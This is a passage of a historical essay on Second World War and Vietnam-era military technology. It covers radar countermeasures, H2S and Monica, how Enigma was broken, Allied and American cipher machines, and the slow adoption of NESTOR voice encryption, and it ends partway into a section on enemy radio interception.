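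If Bomber Command had used Window from the start of the Ruhr campaign, the big early saving would have come over the Ruhr instead of Hamburg. The net gain would have been the lasting reduction of a third of a percentage point in the loss rate, applied to another 18,506 sorties, or about 60 aircraft. In July 1943 the Chiefs of Staff estimated that using Window from April would have saved 286 aircraft. That is exactly a third of the 858 lost, so they were assuming that Window would go on preventing a third of the losses month after month.

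The figure of 60 is uncertain, however. Webster and Frankland believe that without Window the loss rate would have risen above the Ruhr level, because German night fighting was improving and the raids were going deeper into Germany. If the rate would otherwise have reached 6 percent that autumn, Window's lasting effect was to lower it by about 1.6 percentage points, and by the same arithmetic the delay led to the loss of around 300 aircraft. The case against the delay therefore depends mostly on how much Window still reduced losses after the Germans had adjusted to it, which nobody could measure directly.

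Waiting to use a device can also change how many aircraft the surprise protects. Bomber Command had just over 500 aircraft available with crews on an average day at the beginning of 1943 and 974 by March 1944, so a surprise of the same length would have protected many more of them at the later date. But an enemy who learns of a device before facing it can prepare a countermeasure or use the device first, and Germany had known about foil since 1942.

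Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters until late 1943, said after the war that the British had introduced Window at exactly the right time. If they had used it earlier, he thought, German industry could probably have built large numbers of radars immune to it. By July 1943 the V-2 missile and other programs had taken up nearly all of the industry's spare capacity. Kammhuber was judging in hindsight, and British leaders had not delayed for that reason. But his account suggests that a surprise lasts longer when the enemy's engineers are already busy.

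### Flying the magnetron over Germany

H2S raised a different fear, that Germany would recover its secret component, the cavity magnetron, and build better radars of its own. John Randall and Harry Boot devised the cavity magnetron at the University of Birmingham in 1940. A heated rod at its center gives off electrons, and a magnet bends their paths so that they sweep past cavities cut into a surrounding block of copper. This makes the cavities resonate, as a bottle does when someone blows across its neck, and produce powerful radio waves. Early magnetrons gave thousands of watts at a wavelength of about nine centimeters, short enough for the aerial to fit inside an aircraft.

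H2S used such an aerial, rotating under the bomber. Calm water reflected the pulses away from the aircraft and buildings sent them back strongly, so coasts, rivers and towns appeared on a screen as a rough map. Bomber Command wanted H2S because navigation aids that depended on transmitters in England reached only about 220 miles, which was enough for the Ruhr but not for Berlin.

The magnetron's solid copper block would survive almost any crash and any reasonable demolition charge. Cherwell wanted the designers to use a klystron, a more fragile type of valve whose loss would matter less. But test sets with klystrons had only a twentieth to a thirtieth of the power and detected a town at 10 miles, compared with 35 for the magnetron. The designers also argued that Germany would need two years to turn a captured magnetron into a working radar. Churchill released the magnetron to Bomber Command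 on 15 September 1942.

In the recorded interview *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, Bernard Lovell said this secrecy caused a delay of "six vital months". He had led the H2S team, so he was not neutral about delays to his own equipment. He also noted that Germany had known about the magnetron but had not used it.

H2S radar guided its first raid, on Hamburg, on 30 January 1943. On the night of 2/3 February, a German fighter shot down a Stirling bomber carrying an H2S set near Rotterdam. Luftwaffe technicians salvaged everything but the display and soon obtained a second set. They mounted one of the sets on a tower in Berlin, fitted it with their own display, and got a clear picture of the city.

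The find shocked German radar scientists because most had believed that such short waves had little practical use. Telefunken, a leading electronics firm, had closed its centimeter-wave laboratory only in November. The capture therefore revealed that the approach worked, which was more valuable than the design itself. Even so, the British designers' estimate was about right. Germany's first airborne radar with a magnetron reached operational trials early in 1945, too late to matter.

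A receiver was much quicker to build than a radar. Listening also tends to work over longer distances, because the outgoing pulse weakens with the square of the distance, while the echo that returns to the radar weakens with the fourth power. Germany's receiver, Naxos, first flew operationally in September 1943, seven months after the Rotterdam crash. Fighter crews could use it to find the bomber stream from up to 22 miles away, but it gave neither range nor height, and they could not use it to home on a single aircraft.

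### Did Naxos cost bombers?

British intelligence learned of the German Naxos receiver in the spring of 1944, and some officers wanted to abandon H2S. Dudley Saward, Bomber Command's liaison with the radar scientists, found that loss rates had fallen from 4 percent to 2 percent while Naxos was in use. He suspected that the receiver's main value to the Germans was as propaganda to frighten the British out of using H2S. The RAF kept H2S until the end of the war.

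Saward's comparison is weaker than it looks because the drop coincided with the arrival of Fishpond, an extra display that used H2S echoes to warn of fighters approaching from below. The result also depends heavily on which months are compared, since Naxos was in service, though in very small numbers, during the disastrous winter over Berlin. A better test would have compared bombers that had H2S switched on with bombers on the same raids that did not.

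Some later judgments are less reassuring. The historian Alfred Price told the Royal Air Force Historical Society seminar that the Germans "certainly got a lot of mileage" out of Naxos. The first aircraft with H2S were the Pathfinders, which marked the target and led the stream, so finding one meant finding the rest. According to Aircrew Remembered, a website on wartime airmen, radiation from H2S increased casualties. Another speaker at the seminar, Martin Streetly, said that German listeners could pick up H2S sets being tested in Norfolk, and that by 1945 they relied as much on listening as on radar to track raids.

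So H2S probably helped the defenders find raids, even if few pilots could follow its signals to a particular bomber. Saward's figures are consistent with some harm, though too little to outweigh the other improvements at the time.

### The same magnetron against U-boats

The magnetron produced results sooner over the sea. Patrol aircraft had been hunting German submarines with radar on a wavelength of 1.5 meters, but by the autumn of 1942 the U-boats carried a receiver, Metox, that detected its signals, so they could dive when an aircraft approached. Early in 1943, RAF Coastal Command began to receive a new radar that was built largely from the same parts as H2S and that Metox could not detect. At night, a crew's first warning was often the aircraft's searchlight, which came too late for the submarine to dive.

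U-boat losses rose sharply that summer, though codebreaking and other Allied improvements also contributed. The German navy told its submarines to cross the Bay of Biscay on the surface in daylight and fight off aircraft with their guns. A naval version of Naxos followed, but at first its range was too short to be much use. Later versions gave about a minute's warning, and the crew had to take the aerial inside before the boat could submerge. By the time these were in service, the Allies were moving to three-centimeter radar, which Naxos could not detect.

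This strengthens the argument for deploying the magnetron, but not necessarily for flying it over Germany. Some officers had wanted to reserve it for Coastal Command, since an aircraft shot down at sea was very unlikely to give it away. Bomber Command lost its first set just as the new submarine-hunting radar was coming into service, which gave German engineers several months' head start on a receiver. If they had used that time better, Britain might have lost the advantage of surprise at sea. They were slow mainly because Germany had stopped research in the field and lacked suitable crystal detectors, which British planners could not have counted on.

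### Monica becomes a beacon

Monica was a small radar in a bomber's tail that sent pulses backward and warned the crew when something returned an echo. It measured distance but not direction. In a stream of several hundred aircraft, the echo often came from another bomber, and crews found Monica almost useless.

The Germans obtained an intact Monica set in February 1943, seven days after the radar entered operational use. Siemens developed a receiver called Flensburg to pick up Monica's signal, with aerials on the wings and tail of a night fighter, and crews began using it early in 1944. Flensburg worked much better than Naxos for the final approach because Monica transmitted continually toward the rear, where a fighter wanted to be, and the pilot could follow the signal to an individual bomber.

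The British should have recognized the danger, because they were doing the same thing to the Germans. From June 1943 RAF night fighters carried Serrate, a receiver that detected the radar on German fighters. In its first three months one squadron made about 1,180 contacts with it, but these led to only 20 combats and 13 claimed victories, partly because the squadron's Beaufighters were too slow. German fighters had an easier target, since a loaded bomber was slower than a fighter and flew a fairly predictable course.

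Bomber Command was nevertheless slow to accept that its own transmissions were attracting fighters. The argument over H2S went on for months in 1944, and doubts about Naxos made it easier to dismiss the whole idea. Losses alone could not settle the matter, because crews shot down by fighters using Flensburg seldom came home, and those who did could not know how the fighter had found them. This was a silent compromise of the kind described in the first section.

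Britain discovered this by accident when a German Ju 88 night fighter landed at Woodbridge, in Suffolk, on the morning of 13 July 1944. Its crew had flown a compass course in exactly the wrong direction. The aircraft carried Flensburg and the new SN-2 radar. The crew explained that they used Flensburg to home on Monica and Naxos only for early warning.

Accounts differ on what Bomber Command did next. Price said the RAF "promptly withdrew" Monica from its bombers once it had worked out what Flensburg was for. In another account, Fishpond was already replacing Monica on most aircraft, and the RAF told crews who still had Monica to turn it off. The RAF looks less decisive in the second account, although turning Monica off protected a bomber as well as removing it would have.

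The RAF gave up almost nothing to fix the flaw, but the Germans had probably been exploiting it for about six months. Monica had helped the bombers so little that even modest losses to Flensburg would have outweighed its benefit. Better security testing, such as having an RAF fighter with a suitable receiver try to follow a bomber over England, might have caught the problem before the first flight.

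British night fighters kept using Monica after the bombers gave it up. When the radar showed an aircraft closing from behind, the pilot let it come within about 5,000 feet, then turned in a full circle to try to get behind it.

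## Cipher machines adopted early and read in secret, 1926 to 1945

Bomber Command learned of Monica's flaw because a German crew landed at the wrong airfield, but no similar accident showed Germany that its Enigma cipher machine was insecure. The German navy adopted Enigma in 1926, Polish mathematicians worked out the army version's wiring in 1932, and by 1945 the Allies had broken into more than 200 separate Enigma networks, though many only occasionally. Many of the German officers responsible did not accept that Enigma had been broken until the British government admitted it in 1974.

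A cipher machine scrambles a message letter by letter according to a key, the settings that sender and receiver share. The German navy adopted the Enigma machine early, in 1926, to try to fix a weakness that the enemy had already exploited, and it was not passing over a safer system. It had relied on codebooks in the First World War, and the British had read many of its messages. British authors had said so in print by 1923.

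### How Enigma enciphers a letter

An Enigma looked like a portable typewriter with 26 small lamps above the keys. Pressing a key sent a current through the machine and lit one lamp, which showed the enciphered letter. In the common army and air force model, the current took this path:

1. The plugboard swapped some letters in pairs. If a cable joined A to X, pressing A sent the current on as X.
2. Three rotors, discs with 26 contacts on each face and a maze of wires between them, changed the letter three more times.
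3. The reflector, a fixed disc at the far end, joined its contacts in 13 pairs and sent the current back by a different route.
4. The current passed back through the rotors and the plugboard to a lamp.

The right-hand rotor moved one place with every keystroke and periodically advanced the middle rotor, so the substitution kept changing. The receiver set an identical machine the same way, typed the enciphered letters and read the original text from the lamps.

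*The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma* (Miller, 2019) calculates how many settings an enemy who knew the rotor wiring faced each day.

| What the enemy had to find | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Which ten pairs of letters the plugboard joined | 150,738,274,937,250 |
| Which three of the five rotors were in use, and in what order | 60 |
| Starting positions of the three rotors | 17,576 |
| Positions of the rings that made the next rotor turn | 676 |
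| All of these multiplied together | about 10²³ |

A codebreaker testing a billion Enigma settings a second would need more than three million years to try them all. The huge number of settings reassured the Germans, but it measures security only if the enemy has to find every part of the setting at once. Most of that number comes from the plugboard, and both the Poles and the British found ways to search for the rotor settings without trying every plugboard arrangement.

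### What Germany gained

Moving tanks and aircraft cannot use telephone lines, so they rely on radio, which anyone can listen to. Commanders who did not trust their cipher would have had to say less by radio or wait for couriers. A photograph in the Mathematical Association of America article *The Theorem that Won the War* shows an Enigma in a German radio tank during the Battle of France in May 1940.

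In a 1970 book, Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, credited the combination of radio and Enigma with the rapid attacks "which overwhelmed France and might have overwhelmed Britain", according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*. Bonatz had reason to praise the system, but the general point is sound. Wide adoption mattered as well as early adoption, because a cipher machine is useful only when both sender and receiver have one. By the start of the war the army, navy, air force, police, railways and Nazi Party all had their own versions.

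Germany also gained much of this benefit before its enemies could do much damage. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, read messages in the German air force's main key for part of the campaign in France, but the Allies had no reliable way to get the results to retreating commanders in time.

### The Polish break of December 1932

A German official sold Enigma documents to French intelligence, which passed them to Poland. In December 1932 Marian Rejewski, a mathematician in the Polish Cipher Bureau, used these documents and intercepted messages to work out the wiring inside the rotors without having seen the military machine.

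He then needed the settings for each day, and German procedure helped him. Each day, every operator on a network began from the same rotor position. The operator then chose three letters as the key for his message and typed them twice, in case radio interference garbled one copy. After sending the six enciphered letters, he turned his rotors to the three he had chosen and enciphered the message. Short and Dagan (2013), in *Components and Mathematics of the Enigma Electromechanical Rotor Ciphers*, say that this kind of redundancy made the Poles' work easier.

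The first and fourth letters sent were encipherments of the same unknown letter. Call it x, and suppose that it came out as K the first time and T the second. Because the reflector made every substitution work in both directions, K at the first position would turn back into x. So the first position followed by the fourth position gives

K → x → T

and Rejewski could link K to T without knowing x. With sixty or eighty messages he could usually link every letter to another. If K led to T, T to B and B back to K, those three formed a loop.

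The plugboard changed which letters were in a loop but not how long the loops were, so the Poles could ignore the roughly 100 billion ways of connecting six plugboard cables when finding the rotor settings. The loop lengths depended only on the order and starting positions of the rotors. In the early 1930s the army had three rotors, which gave 6 orders × 17,576 positions = 105,456 cases. The Poles spent over a year cataloguing the loop lengths for every case, after which they could usually look up a day's rotor settings in under half an hour.

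Germany changed the procedure in September 1938 and issued two more rotors that December, which raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles lacked the equipment to keep up. In July 1939, a few weeks before the German invasion, they gave their methods and copies of the machine to Britain and France.

In May 1940, most German networks stopped enciphering the message key twice. A US Navy study, Crypto Cellar Research's *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), reports that the link between Berlin and the naval attaché in Tokyo kept doing this until January 1945.

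### Guessed words and careless operators

With the repeated key gone, Bletchley's codebreakers relied mainly on cribs, their term for guessed stretches of the original text. The reflector helped again because it could not send current back along the wire it had arrived by, which meant no letter could be enciphered as itself. A codebreaker could slide a crib along the enciphered text and reject any position where a letter lined up with itself. With a thirty-letter crib, this test ruled out about 69 percent of wrong positions on average.

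The crib then went to a bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing had designed for Bletchley. The bombe ran through the rotor settings, just over a million if all sixty rotor orders were possible. At each setting it tested an assumed plugboard connection by tracing what followed from it. If A was joined to C, the crib might imply that G was joined to M, and so on until the connections contradicted each other. Enough contradictions ruled out the rotor setting.

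The plugboard cables made this much easier because each one swapped two letters in both directions. According to the US Navy study on Crypto Cellar Research, the German navy could have avoided this two-way swap by using separate wires, which would have been no harder to manufacture. The study also criticizes the rotors' regular movement, which the navy could have disrupted by cutting more notches in their rings, even aboard ship.

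It criticizes the users most harshly, however. German headquarters kept repeating stock phrases and sent identical messages in several keys, so breaking one key gave codebreakers a crib for the others. Some operators chose three neighboring letters on the keyboard as a message key, or used a girlfriend's name. The clerks who compiled the navy's key lists tried to be unpredictable by not repeating a rotor order within a month, although random selection would probably have produced a repeat. This halved the work of the Allied machines.

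Some users of nearly the same machine were much better protected than others. According to a mid-November 1944 report that Ratcliff cites, Bletchley was breaking 77 percent of air force traffic but only 18 percent of army traffic, though a change in army call signs had made that month unusually difficult.

### The fourth rotor

The naval Enigma was harder to break, but by August 1941 Bletchley was reading it regularly. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a machine with a fourth rotor, which multiplied the number of possible starting positions by 26. Bletchley's bombes were built for three rotors, and the Allies read almost nothing these U-boats sent or received until December.

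Other ships and stations still had three-rotor machines, so the designers wired the new parts so that, in one position, they made the improved machine behave exactly like the old one. The US Navy study accepts that this was a reasonable concession, but the compatibility let codebreakers work out the new wiring before they captured a copy.

U-boats also used that position for weather reports and other short signals. In October 1942, British sailors took a current weather codebook from the sinking *U-559*, and two of them drowned when the submarine went down. With cribs from the book, a three-rotor bombe could solve the short signals. The codebreakers then had to try only the 26 positions of the fourth rotor to read the day's longer messages.

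Germany's need to keep new machines compatible with old ones thus helped the Allies overcome the upgrade. The army and air force had a similar problem with a reflector that operators could rewire. The new reflector forced the Americans to design a new codebreaking machine, but many units went on using the old one. When the same message went to both kinds of user, the Allies could read the version enciphered with the old reflector and use its text as a crib for the other. The US Navy study recommends changing every part of a cipher system at once, which is very hard to do with tens of thousands of machines spread over a continent.

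### Why the compromise lasted

Enigma is an extreme case of silent compromise. German officers did investigate, several times, but each time they found another explanation for their losses.

*German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter of the US Navy's wartime history, traces German suspicions through U-boat messages. For most of 1943, headquarters blamed its submarine losses on Allied radar and air patrols, which did cause many of them. That August, the naval staff recorded a warning from an agent in the United States that the Americans could read U-boat traffic. The staff called this "very improbable" but ordered another check. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, says that little action followed.

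The most serious alarm came in March 1944, after the Allies had sunk two supply ships within a month in the remote southern Indian Ocean. A U-boat commander who saw the second sinking radioed that the Allies had presumably compromised the supply meetings systematically. Headquarters quickly introduced special settings based on crew members' names and service numbers. These would have helped if someone had stolen a machine or a key list, but they did little against mathematical attack. An investigation concluded that the Allies could have found the ships by direction-finding (locating a transmitter from the bearing of its signals).

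That conclusion was wrong but understandable. American analysts found that U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of their 48 major meetings between September 1943 and March 1944. This was suspicious, but inconsistent enough to have other explanations. The Allies made those explanations more plausible by requiring commanders to have a second source, such as an aircraft sighting, before acting on a decrypted message. They had good reason to protect the secret, as Green and Long's argument about hidden capabilities predicts, because the Germans could easily have made several repairs.

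German specialists also knew that an attack was possible in theory. *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (Mucklow, 2015), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), quotes the captured mathematician Erich Hüttenhain, who told interrogators that a vast installation of punched-card machines might break Enigma, but thought it only slightly possible. Britain and the United States had already built something comparable.

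This belief was convenient because Germany had so many Enigma machines in service. Replacing them in wartime would have taken factories, couriers and training that Germany needed elsewhere, and units with the new machine could not have exchanged messages with units still waiting for it. Engineers did design a successor, but few of the new machines reached service. If investigators had found the cipher unsafe, commanders would have had to stop transmitting or use a system they no longer trusted. Nobody can show that this influenced the investigators, but it gave their superiors good reason to welcome a reassuring answer.

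Cost explains only part of the failure, since the navy could have cut extra notches or varied its phrases regardless of how many machines it had. To find these flaws, the Germans needed their own people to attack the system as hard as the enemy did. Waiting a few years before adopting Enigma would not by itself have revealed them.

### What historians say it cost

The historian David Kahn, whom Miller quotes, concluded that the intelligence from Enigma saved the world "two years of war" and millions of lives. Like the estimates of radar's contribution, this figure cannot be tested. Without the decrypts, the Allies might have used more escorts or bombers, or accepted heavier losses.

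John Keegan was more skeptical about the value of decrypts in the Atlantic. He points out in *The Battle of the Atlantic* (Keegan, 2007) that the great convoy battles of early 1943 took place while the British were frequently reading Enigma messages as fast as the Germans sent them. Those battles are hard to explain if the decrypts were decisive. Part of the explanation is that there were too many U-boats to steer around, and part is that Germany was reading Allied messages too.

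The German evidence supports a similar caution. According to *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, another chapter of the US Navy's history, the U-boats' intelligence from broken Allied ciphers had never been better than in May 1943, the month they lost the battle. Aircraft, radar and escorts could sink a submarine even when its crew knew exactly where their target was.

Germany's original decision to adopt Enigma should be judged against the alternative of using codebooks, which were slower and which Allied codebreakers might well have read too. Enigma probably brought Germany a net gain until about 1941 and a heavy loss afterwards, but the early gain does not justify keeping the same rotor wiring throughout the war.

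### Britain's convoy cipher

The Royal Navy moved to machines much more slowly. The RAF and the British Army used Typex, which resembled Enigma but had more rotors, while the navy still used codebooks for most of its messages, including Naval Cypher No. 3, which it shared with the American and Canadian navies for convoy traffic.

A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a book and wrote down its number. He then disguised the number by adding another from a table, digit by digit and without carrying. If the book gave 4821 and the table gave 3957, he sent 7778. The disguise could be removed if two clerks used the same stretch of the table. If the second clerk's code number was 6140, he sent 9097. Subtracting 7778 from 9097 digit by digit, without borrowing, cancels the table number and leaves 2329, the difference between 6140 and 4821.

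German codebreakers had reconstructed the basic book, so they could usually read part of the text when three messages overlapped in this way. Overlaps were common because the system carried a huge number of similar messages about routes, meeting points and stragglers. According to The Independent's *Revealed*, German codebreakers read up to 80 percent of the traffic at their best. The article mentions this alongside the loss of 1,100 ships in the Atlantic in 1942, but many of those ships were sailing alone off the American coast, where U-boats could find them without decrypts.

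German success had clearer effects on particular convoys. On 13 March 1943 the Allies ordered convoy HX 229 to turn east to avoid a group of U-boats. About 26 hours later, U-boat headquarters suddenly sent the group toward the new route. On 16 March a U-boat on its way to refuel found the convoy by accident, and the attack that followed was what the Germans called their greatest success yet against a convoy. The US Navy's historians thought that the Germans had probably read the diversion order, but not completely, because headquarters put its search lines slightly too far north.

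Bletchley took five months to discover the breach, according to The Independent, partly because only two people there were assigned to protect British naval ciphers. Even then, the Allies did not replace the cipher until 10 June 1943. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* explains that, without conclusive proof, officials were reluctant to order complicated and expensive changes. German investigators had faced much the same problem.

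The Allies were able to prove that the Germans had broken their cipher because they were reading Enigma. In May 1943, a decrypted German message placed convoy HX 237 within about two miles of the position in an Allied dispatch for the same moment, and gave nearly the same speed. German rules warned against passing on such details because the enemy would change his ciphers if he noticed. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, by the US Navy's codebreaking organization, OP-20-G, suggests that the Americans might never have been able to prove the breach if the Germans had followed those rules more carefully.

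The replacement was another book system, and the Americans confirmed two more breaches of it that autumn. Britain's delay in adopting machines therefore did harm. Typex, which closely resembled the broken Enigma, fared much better, partly because the Germans were overconfident about Enigma. Hüttenhain said that his colleagues had made no great effort to solve Typex because they believed that even Enigma was unbreakable.

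### SIGABA, a better machine that took longer

The United States spent years developing SIGABA, its most secure cipher machine of the war. William Friedman, the US Army's leading cryptologist, had broken an earlier American rotor machine because its rotors moved in a regular pattern, so he designed one whose rotors moved according to holes in a paper tape. His assistant Frank Rowlett, who had to make the tapes and hated it, proposed using a second set of rotors to control the movement instead. Friedman resisted for months before accepting the idea in 1935.

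The Army had no money left to build the machine, so Friedman offered the design to the Navy. Navy engineers worked on prototypes from late 1936 to January 1941, overcoming failures caused by heat, damp and vibration. Mucklow writes that they would probably have kept improving the machine for some time if the Battle of France had not persuaded officials to field it. The Army received its first 459 machines in June 1941.

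Five of SIGABA's fifteen rotors enciphered the message, and the other ten controlled how those five moved. An enemy could no longer rely on the right-hand rotor advancing one place with every letter, as most attacks on Enigma did.

Captured German records contain no sign that anyone broke SIGABA. One codebreaking unit's diary for September 1944 records that it had stopped work on what were almost certainly SIGABA messages because the effort was not worthwhile. Prisoners' silence about the machine is weaker evidence than the diary, because Allied interrogators avoided pressing them about it in case the questions revealed too much.

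Waiting for secure ciphers slowed communication. Before 1941 the American services did not fully trust their ciphers, so overseas listening posts typed their most sensitive reports on thin paper and sent them home by registered air mail or ship, which took between several days and several weeks. The United States could tolerate this delay while it was at peace, but it would have been much harder for Germany and Britain, which were at war from 1939.

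SIGABA also weighed 100 pounds, about four times as much as an Enigma, and needed a power supply and armed guards. By the end of the war the services had 10,060 of them, mostly at higher headquarters and on ships. To protect the design, the services would not let their British allies see it.

Because so much of SIGABA's security depended on its removable rotors, the services could restore that security without replacing the whole machine. In the last months of the war in Europe, they wrongly suspected that the enemy had obtained a machine, and on that suspicion alone they made a new set of fifteen rotors for every machine in service, about 150,000 rotors in all. The Navy women who wired the rotors averaged 14 a day each in 1943. At that rate, the new sets required nearly 11,000 days of work for one person, but the services could complete them within months.

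### The M-209 and the useful life of a secret

A 100-pound machine was too heavy for an infantry battalion, so the US Army chose the M-209 for front-line units. This hand-cranked device, designed by the Swede Boris Hagelin, weighed about six pounds and needed no electricity. The factory price was $64, and American forces had received about 140,000 by the end of the war. The M-209 handled only written messages, and American troops still lacked a practical way to encrypt speech when they went to Vietnam two decades later.

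Friedman himself recommended the machine for tactical use, according to the NSA. Klausis Krypto Kolumne, a blog on the history of ciphers, says it was less secure than Enigma and that the Army's cryptologists probably knew this. They accepted it because most of its messages were position reports, supply orders, weather reports and warnings, which lost their value within days or even hours.

German codebreakers did read some M-209 messages. Hüttenhain said that they succeeded only when an operator made a mistake, typically by failing to change the daily key. Such mistakes were understandable, since changing the key meant setting 131 small pins and the sliding lugs on 27 bars, sometimes under fire. The Americans knew of the risk and monitored it. In the memorandum *Evidence of M-209 Solution in ZIP/SAC Reports*, the Signal Security Agency, the Army's codebreaking agency, searched intelligence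 reports for signs that the enemy was succeeding.

The reasoning behind the M-209 fits in one line. A cipher is strong enough for a message if

B > L

where B is the time the enemy needs to read the message and L is the time for which it remains useful to him. *Some Principles*, a paper on cipher design released by the US government, gives the same advice for field ciphers, which need to last only until the information is of no use to an enemy.

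Naval Cypher No. 3 failed this test with convoy HX 229, because the Germans apparently read the diversion order in about a day and an Atlantic crossing took roughly two weeks. Even Enigma sometimes passed. In August 1943 a U-boat commander sent a message naming a place to meet a damaged submarine, and the Allies read it the same day. After aircraft disrupted the meetings, headquarters told another commander to propose a new one in a message with an extra layer of encipherment. The Allies took eight days to read his proposal, too late to ambush a meeting planned for the evening he sent it.

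The danger of fielding a weak cipher depends on what people send with it. The Americans reduced that danger by sending plans and high-level orders with SIGABA and routine traffic with the M-209. This also limited the number of messages sent with SIGABA, since heavy use would have made it easier to attack. Some secrets must be kept for decades, so governments are now replacing ciphers that only a future quantum computer could break.

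L is also easy to underestimate, because old messages can be valuable in bulk. Bletchley's staff cross-referenced every decrypted Enigma message in an enormous index, which they used to follow individual officers and ships for months. German codebreakers built up similar knowledge of convoy habits. A battalion's request for ammunition might be worthless to the enemy within days, but from several hundred such requests the enemy could work out which units it was facing and where their supplies came from.

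## American voice encryption arrives too late and too heavy in Vietnam, 1965 to 1973

American commanders in Vietnam directed battles by voice radio, which was far quicker than enciphering written messages on a machine such as the M-209. In 1964 the NSA began producing a family of strong voice encryptors called NESTOR, but most troops went on speaking in the clear or in homemade codes, and the North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, listened in.

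Unlike the Germans, who never accepted that Enigma was broken, the Americans in Vietnam had plenty of warning. Monitoring teams listened to their own side's radios for years and reported what an enemy could learn. *Working Against the Tide* (Wolfe, Schmidt and Thompson, 1970), a secret history of that monitoring, describes commanders who doubted the warnings or saw no practical alternative.

### What NESTOR added to a radio

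The KY-8 went into vehicles and headquarters, the KY-28 into aircraft, and the KY-38 onto a soldier's back. Each set turned speech into a stream of digits and mixed it with a second, random-looking stream generated from a secret key. A receiving set with the same key generated that second stream too and removed it to recover the speech.

The two encryption sets had to run exactly in step, so a speaker pressed the button and then waited about six-tenths of a second before talking. David Boak, who lectured to newcomers at the NSA and was frank about the agency's mistakes, reports in *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1981) that most pilots guessed the wait at about three seconds. The delay felt intolerable to a pilot who needed to warn another of an enemy fighter.

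Users complained that NESTOR encryptors shortened their radios' range, but NSA tests before and after deployment found no loss. The agency's engineers in Vietnam later reported that the sets typically cut range by 10 percent or more. The tests missed this because technicians had matched each radio perfectly to its encryptor, which repairmen in the field lacked the training and instruments to do.

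The KY-8 also failed in the heat, so crews draped it in wet burlap. The KY-38 with its radio, batteries and spare batteries weighed about 54 pounds. Some Marines split the load between two men joined by a cable, which worked badly in the jungle. Boak believed that most of them decided to carry ammunition instead.

The most stubborn problem was a shortage of cables to connect the encryptors to the radios. The NSA bought the encryptors, the armed services bought the radios, and other organizations made the cables. An Army officer quoted in Maneld's *Remembering the Lessons of the Vietnam War* recalled that the encryptors came through secure channels and the cables through ordinary supply, so they rarely arrived together. The complaint reached the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but nobody solved the problem.

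The Navy installed the KY-28 voice encryptor much faster than the Air Force did. Navy mechanics improvised by fitting it into a space beside the nose wheel of the F-4 fighter, and they equipped nearly every carrier-based fighter. The Air Force chose a major modification with elaborate wiring, which took years. When modified aircraft went home for maintenance, their encryptors went with them, and the replacement aircraft had none. The Navy's faster installation still had limited effect, because carrier pilots used encryption over the sea but switched to unencrypted speech over land.

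### One set in ten

According to *AN/KY-38 Secure Voice System*, it took more than a year after production began for enough ground sets to reach Vietnam, and even then few went below battalion level. Crypto Museum dates full distribution of all three models to 1968. The NSA ran a crash program to build 17,000 more KY-28s and KY-38s and paid a $3 million bonus for quick delivery. The total inventory, in Vietnam and elsewhere, passed 30,000. But by the best estimates in 1970, only about one set in ten was in use.

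Some units did use the NESTOR voice encryption equipment. Signals intelligence units relied on it almost from the outset because they already knew it and believed their traffic needed protection. The admiral commanding naval forces in Vietnam told his pilots he would ground anyone who did not use it, and he grounded some.

A study published in 1971 surveyed about 800 people with some experience of secure voice equipment. Nearly 59 percent said it speeded up and improved their unit's operations, and only 22 percent said it slowed them down. Army users were the most favorable, at 79 percent, while Air Force users were evenly divided. The survey also asked about disadvantages:

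| Disadvantage chosen | Army | Navy | Air Force | Marines | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not reach every station in cipher | 72 | 41 | 101 | 9 | 223 |
| Sets fell out of step and cut off the call | 43 | 31 | 35 | 6 | 115 |
| Size and weight | 39 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 54 |
| Delay before speaking | 7 | 6 | 30 | 3 | 46 |
| Shorter range | 10 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 31 |
| Other | 19 | 17 | 32 | 3 | 71 |

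The most common complaint in the survey was that too many other stations could not talk in cipher. Weight and delay, the best-known complaints, together made up less than a fifth of the answers. But the survey covered people who had used the equipment, so it probably understates how much the weight mattered to infantrymen who left it behind.

Security rules made this problem worse. The NSA at first let only about 250 stations share a key, because more copies meant more chances of losing one. It later raised the limit to 400 and eventually accepted a single countrywide network for aircraft. Until then, two units with working sets might be unable to talk to each other because they held different keys. Radio differences could also keep units from talking, since some had AM radios and others FM.

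Boak rejects the common belief that soldiers left NESTOR behind for fear of punishment if they lost it, calling it a "mythical beast". The Americans lost 1,001 sets in the war, and NSA investigators found no case of anyone being disciplined for it. In the survey, about three-quarters of respondents said worry about loss did not restrict their use of the equipment at all.

Delay and extra work discouraged people from using simpler security measures. One procedure for proving a speaker's identity required a helicopter pilot to look up the answer on a pad strapped to his knee, though he needed both hands and both feet to fly. Soldiers were much keener on the KW-7, which encrypted teletype messages, and used it as far forward as they could get electricity. Boak concluded that people accept security equipment if they see a need for it and it works reasonably well without getting in their way.

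### Home-made codes

Many units invented codes that were quick to use and easy to break. In the "point-of-origin" code, a soldier gave his position as a distance from a named place on the map. An enemy transcript of 1st Infantry Division traffic records one unit as 1.0 kilometer right and 1.1 down from a point called ARM. Beside this the listener wrote the true map reference, 590349, in which the first three digits give the distance east and the last three the distance north, in hundreds of meters. ARM must therefore have been at 580360, since

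580 + 10 = 590 and 360 − 11 = 349

and anyone who worked this out could convert every other position given from ARM. American monitors often broke such codes in under half an hour. A captured enemy soldier said in December 1969 that his team converted them instantly.

Radio habits in the 25th Infantry Division changed quickly in 1967. In April the division received a better paper code from the NSA, with classes on using it, and security violations fell from 1.5 per 10,000 voice transmissions that month to 0.4 in June. But operators found the code too complicated and went back to their own, and by August the rate was 22.3. The commanding general then announced that he would review every violation himself, and the rate fell to 8.0 in September. The division began using the KY-8 in October, and by December the rate was 1.3. The KY-8 probably helped, but the general's threat had already brought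 the rate down sharply.

### The captured intercept unit

American officers did not worry about speaking without encryption. They argued at first that the enemy was not listening, then that he could not understand American military jargon, and finally that he could not react in time.

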